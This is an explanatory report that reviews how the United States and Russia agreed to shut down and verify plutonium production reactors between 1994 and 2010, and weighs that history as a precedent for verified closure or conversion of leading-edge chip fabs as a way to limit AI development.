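# Verified shutdown of US and Russian plutonium production reactors as a precedent for closing chip fabs

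## Production reactors, chip fabs and what it means to verify a closure

A plutonium production reactor is built to make plutonium for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built 27 of them, and the last shut down in 2010. In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement (PPRA), which let each side check that the other's closed reactors stayed closed and committed Russia to stop making weapon-grade plutonium at the three it still ran. Some people who want to slow or cap AI development now propose similar controls on fabs, the factories that make the most advanced computer chips. The reactor agreement is a possible precedent because it covered large industrial plants that rival states had strong reasons to watch.

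In a verified closure, a facility stops production, and another party can check that it has stopped and gets warning if it resumes. In a verified conversion, the facility keeps operating but makes only permitted products, and another party can check that it does.

### How a reactor makes plutonium and heat

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three neutrons. One of these splits another uranium-235 nucleus, which keeps the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs many of the others and becomes uranium-239, which decays within the hour to neptunium-239 and over the next several days to plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb makers want. Graphite in the core slows the neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so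 the reactor can run on natural uranium.

The Russian reactors follow an American design from the 1940s. Von Hippel and Bunn's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors* describes each core as a huge graphite block with 2,700 vertical channels. A typical channel holds a stack of 70 uranium slugs in thin aluminium jackets, and water flowing past them removes about 10 kilowatts of heat from each slug. Each reactor was licensed to run at 1,600 megawatts. Von Hippel and Bunn are nuclear security specialists who took part in the American debate over these plants. They wrote while the reactors were still running, so their article is good evidence on the engineering but a partisan account of the policy.

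As a rule of thumb, a graphite reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At 1,600 megawatts for 300 days a year, that comes to roughly 430 kilograms per reactor, or 1.3 tonnes for three reactors. This fits von Hippel and Bunn's figure of more than a ton a year, enough for 200 Nagasaki-type bombs. They also put each reactor's used fuel at about 1,000 tons a year, so each ton held only about 400 grams of plutonium.

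Leaving the fuel in the reactor longer would have produced more plutonium from it, but that plutonium would have been less suitable for weapons. When plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, about a quarter of the time it turns into plutonium-240 instead of splitting. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously, and the neutrons it releases can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. Operators therefore removed the fuel while plutonium-240 was still only about 6 percent of the plutonium, a share low enough to make it weapon-grade. Fuel in an ordinary power reactor stays in for years, and the plutonium-240 share ends up several times higher.

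The heat comes from the same fissions that supply the neutrons, so an operator cannot make plutonium without producing heat. The first American reactors discharged it into the Columbia River. In Siberia the operators used it to raise steam, which generated a modest amount of electricity and, more importantly, heated whole cities through hot-water networks. Without the last three reactors, von Hippel and Bunn write, a quarter of a million people would have lacked adequate heat through the winter.

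Heating a city with a reactor does not in itself give anyone plutonium for a bomb, because intensely radioactive waste surrounds the plutonium as long as it stays inside the used fuel. The production reactors tied heat to bomb material because their used fuel could not be stored in water for long. Power reactors use ceramic pellets in zirconium tubes, which can sit in a cooling pond for decades. Production reactors used slugs of uranium metal in aluminium jackets, designed to last a few months in the core and then dissolve easily in acid. After a year or so in water, the jackets develop pinholes. Water then reaches the uranium, which oxidises, swells and takes up hydrogen, and uranium in that condition has been known to catch fire on contact with air.

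Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), which owned the reactors, dealt with this by dissolving the fuel and separating out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Von Hippel and Bunn point out that careful control of the water chemistry can prevent the corrosion, but the ponds had no equipment for that and the volume of fuel was enormous. Minatom therefore had a practical reason to keep separating plutonium that it did not need for military purposes, and each winter the reactors ran for heating added to the stockpile.

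### The two fleets

The United States had 14 plutonium production reactors, nine at Hanford in Washington State and five at Savannah River in South Carolina. All had shut down by 1989.

The Soviet Union had 13 plutonium production reactors at three sites. *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (Kovchegin 2020) lists the sites as Mayak in the Urals, the Siberian Chemical Combine at Seversk, and the Mining and Chemical Combine at Zheleznogorsk. Some press reports give 14 reactors, but von Hippel and Bunn also count 13, and this report uses their figure from here on.

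Ten of the 13 Russian reactors shut between 1987 and 1992. Kovchegin attributes this to arms-control treaties that reduced the need for plutonium, to the economic collapse, and to public alarm after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, whose reactors were descended from these. Three were still running in 1997: ADE-4 and ADE-5 at Seversk, which also heated the neighbouring city of Tomsk, and ADE-2 at Zheleznogorsk. The Seversk pair ran until 2008 and ADE-2 until 2010. Russia doesn't publish how much weapon-grade plutonium it had accumulated by the end, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials, cited by Kovchegin, estimates 128 tonnes, give or take 8.

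### What a leading-edge fab does

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A fab builds up billions of transistors and their wiring on each wafer, layer by layer. In the central step, lithography, a machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch, deposit or implant material where the pattern allows. The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks and spends months in the fab.

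For the finest layers the scanner uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes such machines. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) quotes ASML figures showing that one EUV scanner fills 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The masks are specific to a chip design but the scanner is not, so the same production line can make phone processors and AI accelerators (chips designed for training and running AI models) side by side, a flexibility that production reactors lacked.

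The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. An AI accelerator die can be around 800 square millimetres, close to the most a scanner can print in one exposure. About 65 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer. A thousand wafer starts could therefore yield up to 65,000 accelerator dies, less the defective ones, so even a small fraction of a big fab's output is a lot of AI hardware.

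Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. A smaller number means that more circuitry fits into the same area, though the numbers stopped matching any dimension on the chip long ago. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the field, calls its newest nodes N2, A16 and A14. Which nodes count as "leading-edge" changes as new ones arrive. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a refined version of the 5nm generation, so a rule that covered only the newest process would miss much of the hardware that AI companies run.

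A finished wafer must go through several more stages to become an accelerator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and packages them, often in another plant and sometimes in another country. AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce in their own fabs. Advanced packaging places the processor and the memory side by side on a common base. The best-known method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Any of these stages can limit the supply of accelerators, and an inspector could in principle count units at any of them.

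Fabs are hard to overlook. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one uses as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Building a fab typically takes two to four years.

### Who runs leading-edge fabs in late 2026

TSMC owns most of the capacity, and most of that is in Taiwan. SemiWiki lists its 2nm plants as Fab 20 and Fab 22, the latter in Kaohsiung, while 3nm and 5nm production is concentrated in the science park in southern Taiwan. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) relays Taiwanese press reports of plans TSMC has shared with its suppliers. Under those plans, TSMC would produce 90,000 wafers a month at 2nm and 180,000 at 3nm by the end of 2026, rising to 110,000 and 210,000 by mid-2027. These figures are second-hand and describe a plan, so actual output may differ. Part of the increase comes from moving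 5nm equipment to 3nm. TSMC also intends to open another 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028 (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026).

TSMC's largest site abroad is in Phoenix, Arizona. The first fab there has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. In July, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that the second fab was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. The second fab should start making 3nm chips in volume in the second half of 2027, and TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Arizona will get the newest technology late because a Taiwanese law, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC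 starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process. TSMC is also building a leading-edge fab at Kumamoto in Japan.

Two other companies, Samsung and Intel, work at or near the same level. Samsung started 2nm-class production in South Korea in late 2025, and Intel brought its comparable 18A process into production in Arizona at about the same time. Opening dates for any planned fab deserve some scepticism, as both companies have had trouble keeping to their American building schedules. According to the Congressional Research Service, Samsung delayed full-scale production at Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025, and Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030.

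China's main producer, SMIC, is several years behind. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that places SMIC's N+3 process in the 7nm class. That is no longer leading-edge by the strict definition, but it matters here because Chinese AI chip designers depend on it. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC the country's only 7nm-class foundry (a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs). Another Chinese firm, Hua Hong, may become the second. The US government has reportedly moved to cut off equipment for 7nm work there, according to *News tagged fab* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

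Newcomers include Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company with a 2nm pilot line at Chitose, Hokkaido. It plans to begin commercial 2nm production between October 2027 and March 2028 but has delayed its high-end AI chips until fiscal 2028 or later, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). SpaceX and Tesla are also planning a very large plant in Texas called Terafab, which *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described as a proposal in October.

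### Why anyone would limit AI by limiting chips

Training and running the largest AI models takes huge numbers of accelerators. A handful of very large fabs make these chips, and they depend on one supplier for their most important machine, whereas software is easy to copy and research ideas spread through papers and people. Other countries could verify a limit on AI development more easily at the fabs than almost anywhere else, because there are so few to count. Draft treaties that would halt the production of advanced chips are based on this reasoning.

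China offers some evidence that fab capacity can be a constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited output constrains the country's effort to replace Nvidia before any shortage of design skill does. The article is a trade-press commentary about a country under export controls. It supports the claim that scarce fab capacity limits the supply of accelerators, which is weaker than the claim that it limits what AI can do.

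A production halt leaves existing chips running, but accelerators fail or become uneconomic within years. Plutonium lasts far longer. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so ending production left Russia's 128 tonnes in place. If accelerator output doubles every year, about half of all the accelerators ever made date from the past twelve months, so an early halt would keep the total far below where it was heading. Better algorithms would still get more out of the remaining chips each year, and a halt that also stopped chips for phones and medical equipment would cost far more than the loss of unwanted plutonium.

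### Four states of a plant

"Closed" can mean several things, and an inspector has a different job in each case.

| State | Production reactor | Leading-edge fab | What a verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | Fuel in the core, chain reaction stopped, crew on site | Machines ready, no wafer starts | Nothing is in production now, with monitoring close to continuous |
| Shut but restartable | Fuel removed, structure intact | Machines off but still in place | No one is preparing a restart, and the warning time is long enough to act on |
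| Converted | Still gives heat, no longer makes weapon-grade plutonium | Still makes chips, but no prohibited ones | What the plant makes, and that nothing prohibited leaves it |
| Dismantled | Core entombed or taken apart | Production machines removed | The plant cannot return to service, and its key parts are not at work elsewhere |

How often a shut but restartable plant needs inspecting depends on how long a restart would take. Suppose it takes six months from the first visible work to the first product, and the operator begins the day after an inspection. Yearly inspections could miss the whole restart, while quarterly ones would give at least three months' warning before the first product. Seals and cameras can allow longer gaps between inspections, provided someone checks them in time.

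Conversion is harder to verify because a converted plant keeps operating. Its heat, traffic and power use may look much as they did before, so the inspector has to examine the product or what goes into it. This means checking the fuel and how long it stays in the core at a reactor, or the designs on the wafers at a fab. The Russian reactors provide no experience of verifying conversion. The 1997 plan was to convert them, but Kovchegin records that no one ever modified them and that they made weapon-grade plutonium until they shut down.

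The two governments agreed that inspections of a shut reactor would end only once its owner had dismantled it so thoroughly that it could not restart. Russia's disposal of an older reactor at Seversk between 2011 and 2015 shows what that can involve. The work was done in place, cost 2.3 billion roubles (about $32 million), and piloted a method that removes most of the equipment, leaves the graphite in the shaft, and fills the shaft with concrete and a clay mixture.

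No one will reuse that graphite, but a fab's equipment can be crated and shipped. VerWey puts the building and its supporting structures at only 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost of a new plant, and most of the rest is equipment. Tools from a closed fab may end up in a fab in another country, so a verifier would have to track the EUV scanners after they left the building.

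## What the 1994, 1997 and 2003 agreements required

No agreement required Moscow to shut the ten reactors it closed between 1987 and 1992 or barred it from restarting them. The United States was also free to restart its own closed reactors. Agreements signed in 1994, 1997 and 2003 were meant to make these closures binding and to set an end date for the last three Russian reactors. The texts and accompanying official statements are good evidence of what each government promised, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it complied.

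### Pledges and the Markey amendment

Mikhail Gorbachev's government was already closing plutonium reactors in 1989, when he endorsed the idea of a ban on producing material for bombs. He also announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU), the other main bomb material, for weapons. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin committed Russia to ending plutonium production by 2000. *Stemming Russia's Plutonium Tide* (Perry, 1997) attributes his pledge to domestic worry about reactor safety and foreign worry about the plutonium. In July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would no longer reprocess plutonium. A later government could drop any of these declarations.

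Perry represented the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in Washington. He relied mostly on unclassified government papers and interviews with American officials, congressional staff and contractors, so his account is much better informed about the American government than the Russian one.

In 1993 Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, sought a firmer commitment from Russia through an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 1994. The amendment withheld $75 million that the United States was due to contribute to a plutonium store near Mayak. The money could be released only after the secretary of state certified to Congress that Russia had promised to stop separating weapon-grade plutonium and was doing everything practical to stop as early as possible.

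The amendment covered reprocessing but not the reactors. Minatom could not store the corroding fuel for long, so a promise to stop separating plutonium meant in practice that it would have to close the reactors, change their fuel or build much better storage.

Perry credits the amendment with giving both governments a reason to negotiate. Yeltsin repeated his pledge in private messages to President Clinton, and in December 1993 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin agreed to set up a working group on closing the reactors. On 16 March 1994 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the head of Minatom, Viktor Mikhailov, signed a protocol in which Russia proposed to stop producing and separating weapon-grade plutonium within one year of getting an alternative energy source. The protocol committed the United States to help with studies and with finding finance, but not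 to pay for the replacement energy plants.

The next day Secretary of State Warren Christopher certified that Russia had met Markey's conditions. By then Russia had offered to stop only after someone built replacement power plants, and no one had agreed to build them. The amendment had led to a negotiation and a conditional offer, but its wording seemed to require more.

### The June 1994 agreement

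Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the U.S.-Russian *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors* in Washington on 23 June 1994. It has three articles and an annex that lists the reactors. Article I required every listed reactor to "permanently cease operations no later than the year 2000" and barred those already shut down from resuming operation. The annex includes all 13 Russian reactors but only 13 of the 14 American ones. It omits the K reactor at Savannah River without giving a reason.

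Article II barred both countries from using plutonium in weapons if the listed reactors produced it after the agreement entered into force. The governments gave themselves six months from signature to work out how to check this. Either side could withdraw on a year's notice, but the ban would continue to apply to plutonium made while the agreement was in force.

The difficulty lay in the second paragraph of Article I, which dealt with heat and electricity. The two governments committed to adopting "agreed steps" on the understanding that replacement energy sources "should be developed on the same schedule" as the closures. The paragraph did not specify who would develop them. Perry writes that the United States promised in the agreement to help Russia "identify funding", but the published text does not contain that phrase or mention money. Later studies estimated that coal or gas plants would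 cost $700 million to $1 billion, and that the nuclear plants Minatom preferred would cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

Under Article III, the agreement would take effect only when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes about their internal procedures for bringing it into force. Such an exchange is normally a formality, but it gave Russia a way to delay the agreement until its demands were met. In August 1994, Russia stated that it wanted satisfactory progress on a way to fund the replacement plants before it would allow any compliance measures. It also wanted a separate agreement on exchanging classified data. Negotiators had nearly finished the compliance rules by December, when the six months ran out, but Russia then broke off the talks, citing the missing agreement on classified data. The two governments never exchanged the notes, so the agreement never took effect.

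American accounts differ in how they explain the failure. The White House later said that Russia had blocked the agreement because there was no alternative energy plan for the Siberian regions. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to a dispute over who would pay. The evidence favours GAO's explanation. In February 1994, Chernomyrdin had sent Gore a list of options for replacing the reactors with fossil-fuel plants, so the governments had ideas for plants but no agreement on who would pay for them. Perry adds that the text included the shutdown and verification terms Washington wanted but not the firm funding assurances Moscow wanted. He also notes that Minatom had its own reasons to hold out, including the thousands of jobs that depended on the reactors.

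The ban covered only plutonium produced after the agreement entered into force, which never happened, so it never applied to any plutonium. There was also still no bilateral ban on restarting the reactors that had already closed. In October 1994 Russia announced that it would stop turning newly separated plutonium oxide into metal for weapons, and its defence ministry stopped paying Minatom for the material. But this was another unilateral statement, and the United States had no right to verify it.

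Minatom was still producing plutonium, but the military no longer bought it, which made a cheaper solution attractive. A 1995 joint study estimated that changing the fuel in the three reactors would cost about $160 million, a fraction of the price of new plants. In January 1996, O'Leary and Mikhailov agreed to start designing the conversion.

### The Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement of 1997

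Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the PPRA in Moscow on 23 September 1997. It entered into force immediately, with no further exchange of diplomatic notes needed. The White House issued a statement and fact sheets the same day, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) reprints in full. The US government wrote them to announce a success, so they are reliable on the main duties but less reliable on exact wording. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors* agrees with them on the central points.

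Neither country was allowed to restart a plutonium production reactor that it had already shut down. The ban covered all 14 American reactors and ten Russian ones, and each side could install seals or other monitoring equipment on the other's reactors. The ban was the most even-handed of the obligations, and neither side had to close anything to comply with it.

Russia also had to convert its three operating reactors by the end of 2000, with American help, so that they no longer made weapon-grade plutonium. The White House expected the conversion work to begin only in 2000, which left a year at most for three reactors. According to Perry, the new fuel would cut plutonium output to between a tenth and a hundredth of its previous level. The remaining plutonium would contain too much plutonium-240 to be well suited to weapons. The fuel would use uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, and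 Russia would declare each year how much highly enriched uranium had gone into it. When negotiators finished most of the package in January 1997, they had still not decided whether the fuel should be highly enriched.

The converted reactors would close at the end of their normal lifetimes, subject to safety. The White House gave no date, and a "normal lifetime" was hard to define because the reactors had run 20 years past their original design life, as GAO reported in 2004. Perry expected their scheduled lives to end around 2010. In a 2003 press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia Agreement on Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdowns, March 12*, the US energy department gave them about 15 more years, until about 2018. The PPRA's closure terms were therefore weaker than those of the 1994 text, which had required all three reactors to stop permanently by 2000.

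The 1997 agreement was stronger on plutonium than the 1994 agreement because its ban took effect. Russia promised not to use in weapons any plutonium that the three reactors made between signature and conversion, or any uranium it later recovered from the converted reactors' fuel. The United States wanted to monitor all plutonium produced since Russia's announcement of October 1994, while Russia wanted monitoring to cover only plutonium produced after signing. They settled on all plutonium separated in 1997 or later, which included plutonium produced since the beginning of 1995.

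The agreement put the amount of plutonium it covered at between 4.5 and 9 tonnes. The upper figure equals six years of production, from 1995 to 2000, at the American estimate of 1.5 tonnes a year, so it depended on conversion finishing on time. The agreement did not cover the much larger stock that Russia had built up before 1995.

A Joint Implementation and Compliance Commission would oversee all of this, settle any issues and consider further measures. The White House summary mentions no outside arbitrator and no penalty for missing a deadline, so disputes would be left to the two governments.

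The White House described the agreement as a cap on both countries' stockpiles of weapon-grade plutonium and as the first US–Russian limit on warhead materials, since earlier treaties had limited missiles and bombers. But the agreement would cap the stockpiles only if the reactors were converted. Until then, Russia could keep making weapon-grade plutonium as long as it kept the new material out of weapons.

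### The companion agreement on paying for conversion

The PPRA promised American help but did not fund it. A separate agreement, signed the same day by the US Department of Defense (DOD) and Minatom, provided the money. It set 31 December 2000 as the deadline for the three reactors to stop producing "non-reactor grade" plutonium, a term defined in the PPRA (DOD and Minatom 1997). Ordinary American usage places a "fuel grade" between weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium, so the legal target may have been stricter than the "weapon-grade" target in the press statements.

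The Department of Defense committed up to $10 million, to be spent first on design and testing, and then on fuel channels, safety systems, fuel manufacturing and better ponds for used fuel. According to Arms Control Today, the department stated in a side letter that it intended to provide up to $70 million more. The White House made this additional money conditional on project milestones and authorisation by Congress. The firm American commitment was thus about 7 percent of the expected $150 million total, and Russia was to cover roughly half of the total.

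The Pentagon would provide money in stages tied to milestones that the two sides still had to write. If Minatom missed a milestone, or the Pentagon failed to provide the agreed funds for one, either side could ask for consultations, which had to begin within 30 days. If the two sides did not agree within a set period, either could suspend the arrangement by written notice. American officials could audit the use of the aid up to three times a year during the agreement and for three years after it ended.

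The companion agreement only partly settled who would pay for conversion, the question that had blocked the 1994 agreement. The United States and Russia would both pay, and each could stop work if the other fell short. But the two sides were to carry out the PPRA's conversion duty under the companion agreement, so a suspension would have left that duty in place without the means to meet it. The companion agreement would last four years, or less if the 1992 agreement on American disarmament aid to Russia expired earlier. Unless the two sides extended it, it would end in September 2001, nine months after the conversion deadline.

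The package also included a memorandum on liability, signed by the US Department of Energy and Minatom, and a joint statement in which the heads of the American and Russian nuclear regulators promised to consult on the safety of the conversion.

### The return to closure in 2003

The conversion deadline passed with all three reactors unmodified. Kudrik (2001), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that Minatom had told the United States in February 2000 that conversion was no longer expedient and had proposed fossil-fuel plants. Minatom estimated the cost at up to $300 million and expected the United States to provide most of it. It then reversed its position more than once. In 2001 a Russian government decree set new dates of the end of 2005 for the two Seversk reactors and the end of 2006 for the one at Zheleznogorsk. Alimov (2001), also writing for Bellona, presented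 the decree as an extension of the reactors' working lives, while Nuclear Engineering International described it as an order to stop production.

The same year, the two governments agreed to pursue replacement plants instead of conversion. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown* reports that they had come to believe conversion would probably make the reactors less safe and, because of the HEU fuel, might create a proliferation risk.

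US Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham and Minatom head Aleksandr Rumyantsev signed the new deal in Vienna on 12 March 2003. *Executive Agreements Database* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith) lists three agreements, all of which took effect that day. One amended the PPRA, one amended a 1997 memorandum, and the third was a new agreement between the US Department of Energy and Minatom on ending plutonium production at the three reactors.

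The United States would pay to refurbish an existing fossil-fuel plant at Seversk and build a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would shut down and decommission the three reactors, and would bring the replacement plants into service, fuel them and maintain them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the energy department that ran the programme, later wrote in *Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production* that the plants were provided "in exchange for the permanent shutdown" of the reactors. American negotiators did not insist that Russia contribute to construction because, GAO reports, they feared that it might be unable to pay its share and that this would delay the shutdown.

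According to GAO, Russia agreed in 2003 to shut all three reactors by 2006, which fits the 2001 decree, and also to shut them as soon as the new plants could supply enough heat and electricity. The American construction schedule had the Seversk plant ready in 2008 and the Zheleznogorsk plant in 2011, dates that many accounts mistake for the agreement's deadlines. Russia therefore could not keep both commitments unless the cities went without heat. The energy department settled the conflict in favor of the second commitment when it stated in its press release that the reactors would run until the replacement plants were working.

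GAO also found that the agreement did not set out the steps for shutting a reactor, how long they should take, or what a plant had to achieve to get its licence and enter service. Without such terms, either side could dispute whether the condition for closure had been met. GAO recommended agreeing on the steps and amending the dates to match the construction schedule, and the energy department accepted both. By 2006 NNSA listed the shutdown dates as 2008 and 2011 and had linked key shutdown tasks to construction milestones.

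| Agreement | Duty for the three operating reactors | Deadline | Who would pay | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | Close permanently | 2000 | Not settled | Never entered into force |
| September 1997 | Convert, then close at the end of their normal lives | Conversion by 31 December 2000; no date for closure | The United States and Russia, about half each | On signature |
| March 2003 | Close permanently once replacement plants can carry the load | 2006 in the agreement; 2008 and 2011 in the construction schedule | The United States for the plants; Russia for shutdown and decommissioning | On signature |

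ADE-4 and ADE-5 at Seversk shut in April and June 2008, and ADE-2 at Zheleznogorsk on 15 April 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). All three shutdowns fell within the American construction schedule but came well after 2006. The panel estimates that the reactors had produced 18 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium since 1994, twice the upper estimate in the PPRA. The 1997 ban on using that material in weapons still applied after the missed deadlines, because it ran until conversion and had no fixed end date. The panel reports that Russia has used none of the plutonium in its weapons programme and has stored it on site as oxide.

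## How the shut reactors and the plutonium were monitored

Under the PPRA, American and Russian teams would check that each other's closed reactors stayed closed, and American teams would also check that Russia kept its newly separated plutonium out of weapons. Public evidence of how they did this is limited, and much of it comes from short remarks in an audit, on agency web pages and in a museum catalogue. These sources are enough to show that monitoring took place, and roughly when, but they are poor evidence of how well it worked.

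### Seals on reactors and tags on containers

According to the White House fact sheet in Disarmament Diplomacy, each side's monitors would return periodically to check the seals or other equipment they had installed at shut reactors. Seals show the next inspector whether someone has opened a valve, a hatch or a control cabinet, so although they can't prevent a restart, it can go unnoticed only until the next visit. The White House did not specify how often monitors would visit. Arms Control Today reported that a detailed annex covered verification and that the two sides had to agree on any equipment other than seals, so either government could refuse an instrument that might reveal too much.

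The annex to the 1994 U.S.-Russian agreement lists ten shut Russian reactors: five at Ozersk, the closed city next to Mayak; two at Zheleznogorsk (AD and ADE-1); and three at Seversk (I-1, I-2 and ADE-3). American monitors at Zheleznogorsk and Seversk would therefore work close to reactors that were still making weapon-grade plutonium, while Russian monitors in the United States would visit only reactors that had been idle for years.

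American monitors would check tags and seals on the stored plutonium containers and measure a random selection of them. The tag identifies a container, and the seal shows whether anyone has opened it. The measurements had to confirm that the plutonium inside was weapon-grade and newly produced. Without this check, Russia could have filled the containers with some of its separated civilian plutonium, about 30 tons by von Hippel and Bunn's estimate, and sent the new weapon-grade plutonium to the warhead plants.

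A gamma-ray detector can check both the plutonium's share of plutonium-240 and its age through the container wall. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the relative strength of those rays gives the share of plutonium-240. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was last reprocessed.

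Measuring containers at random is a good way to detect large-scale cheating. If 5 percent of the containers were false, measuring 59 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. Random measurement is much worse at detecting the theft of enough plutonium for a single bomb. If a store held 18 tonnes in 6,000 containers of 3 kilograms each, and someone had emptied three, measuring 100 containers would find at least one of the three only about 5 percent of the time. To detect a theft that small, monitors would have to rely on the seals, which are much faster to check than the plutonium is to measure.

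Neither method would reveal plutonium that Russia never put into the store. American analysts could look for it by comparing the declared total with their own estimates of what the reactors had made, but those estimates were too rough. The White House put the output of the three reactors at 1.5 tonnes a year in 1997, while GAO put it at up to 1.2 tonnes in 2004. The difference of 300 kilograms a year would be enough for dozens of bombs.

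### What began when

Three years after the PPRA took effect, von Hippel and Bunn wrote that there was "still no monitoring in place" for either the shut reactors or the plutonium.

The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *U.S.-Russia Plutonium Agreement Plaque* describes a monitoring visit to Hanford in 1998. After the visit, the Department of Energy presented the plaque to Dan Fenstermacher of the State Department and other members of the delegation. It includes a disabled control panel from a temperature monitor. The museum doesn't mention any Russian participants. The visit may have been a Russian inspection with American escorts, or an American rehearsal for one.

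The museum entry is evidence of activity at one American site in 1998, and it is compatible with what von Hippel and Bunn say about Russia if the Hanford visit was an isolated event. Visits to American reactors were the easy part of the arrangement and could start before the governments had settled the terms of access in Russia.

In June 2004, GAO wrote that American and Russian personnel "regularly inspect" the shut reactors, and that American representatives verified how much plutonium the three running reactors had produced since 1997 and whether it remained in storage. This suggests that routine monitoring of both the Russian reactors and the plutonium began between late 2000 and mid-2004. GAO's auditors had visited Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, but to examine the programme to replace the reactors' heat. They mentioned monitoring only as background on the 1997 agreement, so they may have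 been paraphrasing its terms instead of reporting on actual monitoring visits.

The evidence that monitoring of the plutonium began earlier is weak. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008), Russia began storing the plutonium in 1994 at facilities "open to U.S. monitoring". But the panel relied on an unnamed source, and the facilities could have been open to monitors for years before any arrived.

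### Why monitoring started late

Most of the monitoring burden fell on Russia. Von Hippel and Bunn explain that monitors in the United States only had to confirm that long-shut reactors were still shut, while those in Russia also had to examine plutonium coming out of a working military complex. Russian officials had already delayed the compliance rules for the 1994 agreement.

Russia, unlike the United States, classified the isotopic make-up of its weapon-grade plutonium. The PPRA required American monitors to confirm that a container held weapon-grade material, which is defined by its isotopic make-up. An ordinary gamma-ray detector would have shown them the classified information.

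Engineers can get around this with an information barrier. A computer inside the instrument compares the measured plutonium-240 share with an agreed threshold and shows only a green or a red light. The host needs to know that the instrument does not store or transmit the hidden measurement, and the visitors need to know that a green light reflects the real measurement. Both sides therefore have to inspect the hardware and software before either can use the instrument, and the host usually wants to keep it afterwards. Negotiating these arrangements takes time even when relations are good.

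Access to the sites was also difficult. Seversk and Zheleznogorsk were fenced, guarded cities, and outsiders needed clearance from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, to visit. GAO reported regular inspections during this period but also described two disputes. In November 2003 Minatom turned down an American proposal to reduce plutonium output before the reactors closed. A State Department official thought Minatom was probably concerned about letting Americans in to verify the reduction. In February 2004 Minatom rejected $21 million of American safety work after the two sides failed to agree on how much personal information American workers had to give for security vetting. Russia seems to have accepted visits to shut reactors and sealed containers more readily than visits to operating reactors.

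### How much warning a seal gives

How often someone needs to read a seal depends partly on how fast the reactor could make plutonium. A megawatt-day of heat takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which split roughly 1.05 grams of uranium-235. In a graphite reactor running on natural uranium, about 0.85 atoms of plutonium remain for each fission, so a megawatt-day yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium. At the licensed power of 1,600 megawatts, the daily output is

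1,600 × 0.9 grams ≈ 1.4 kilograms.

The official estimates are similar. The White House's 1.5 tonnes a year from three reactors is also about 1.4 kilograms a day per reactor, and GAO's 1.2 tonnes is about 1.1 kilograms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a state making a bomb. A reactor at full power would produce that much in about six days, or a little over seven at GAO's rate.

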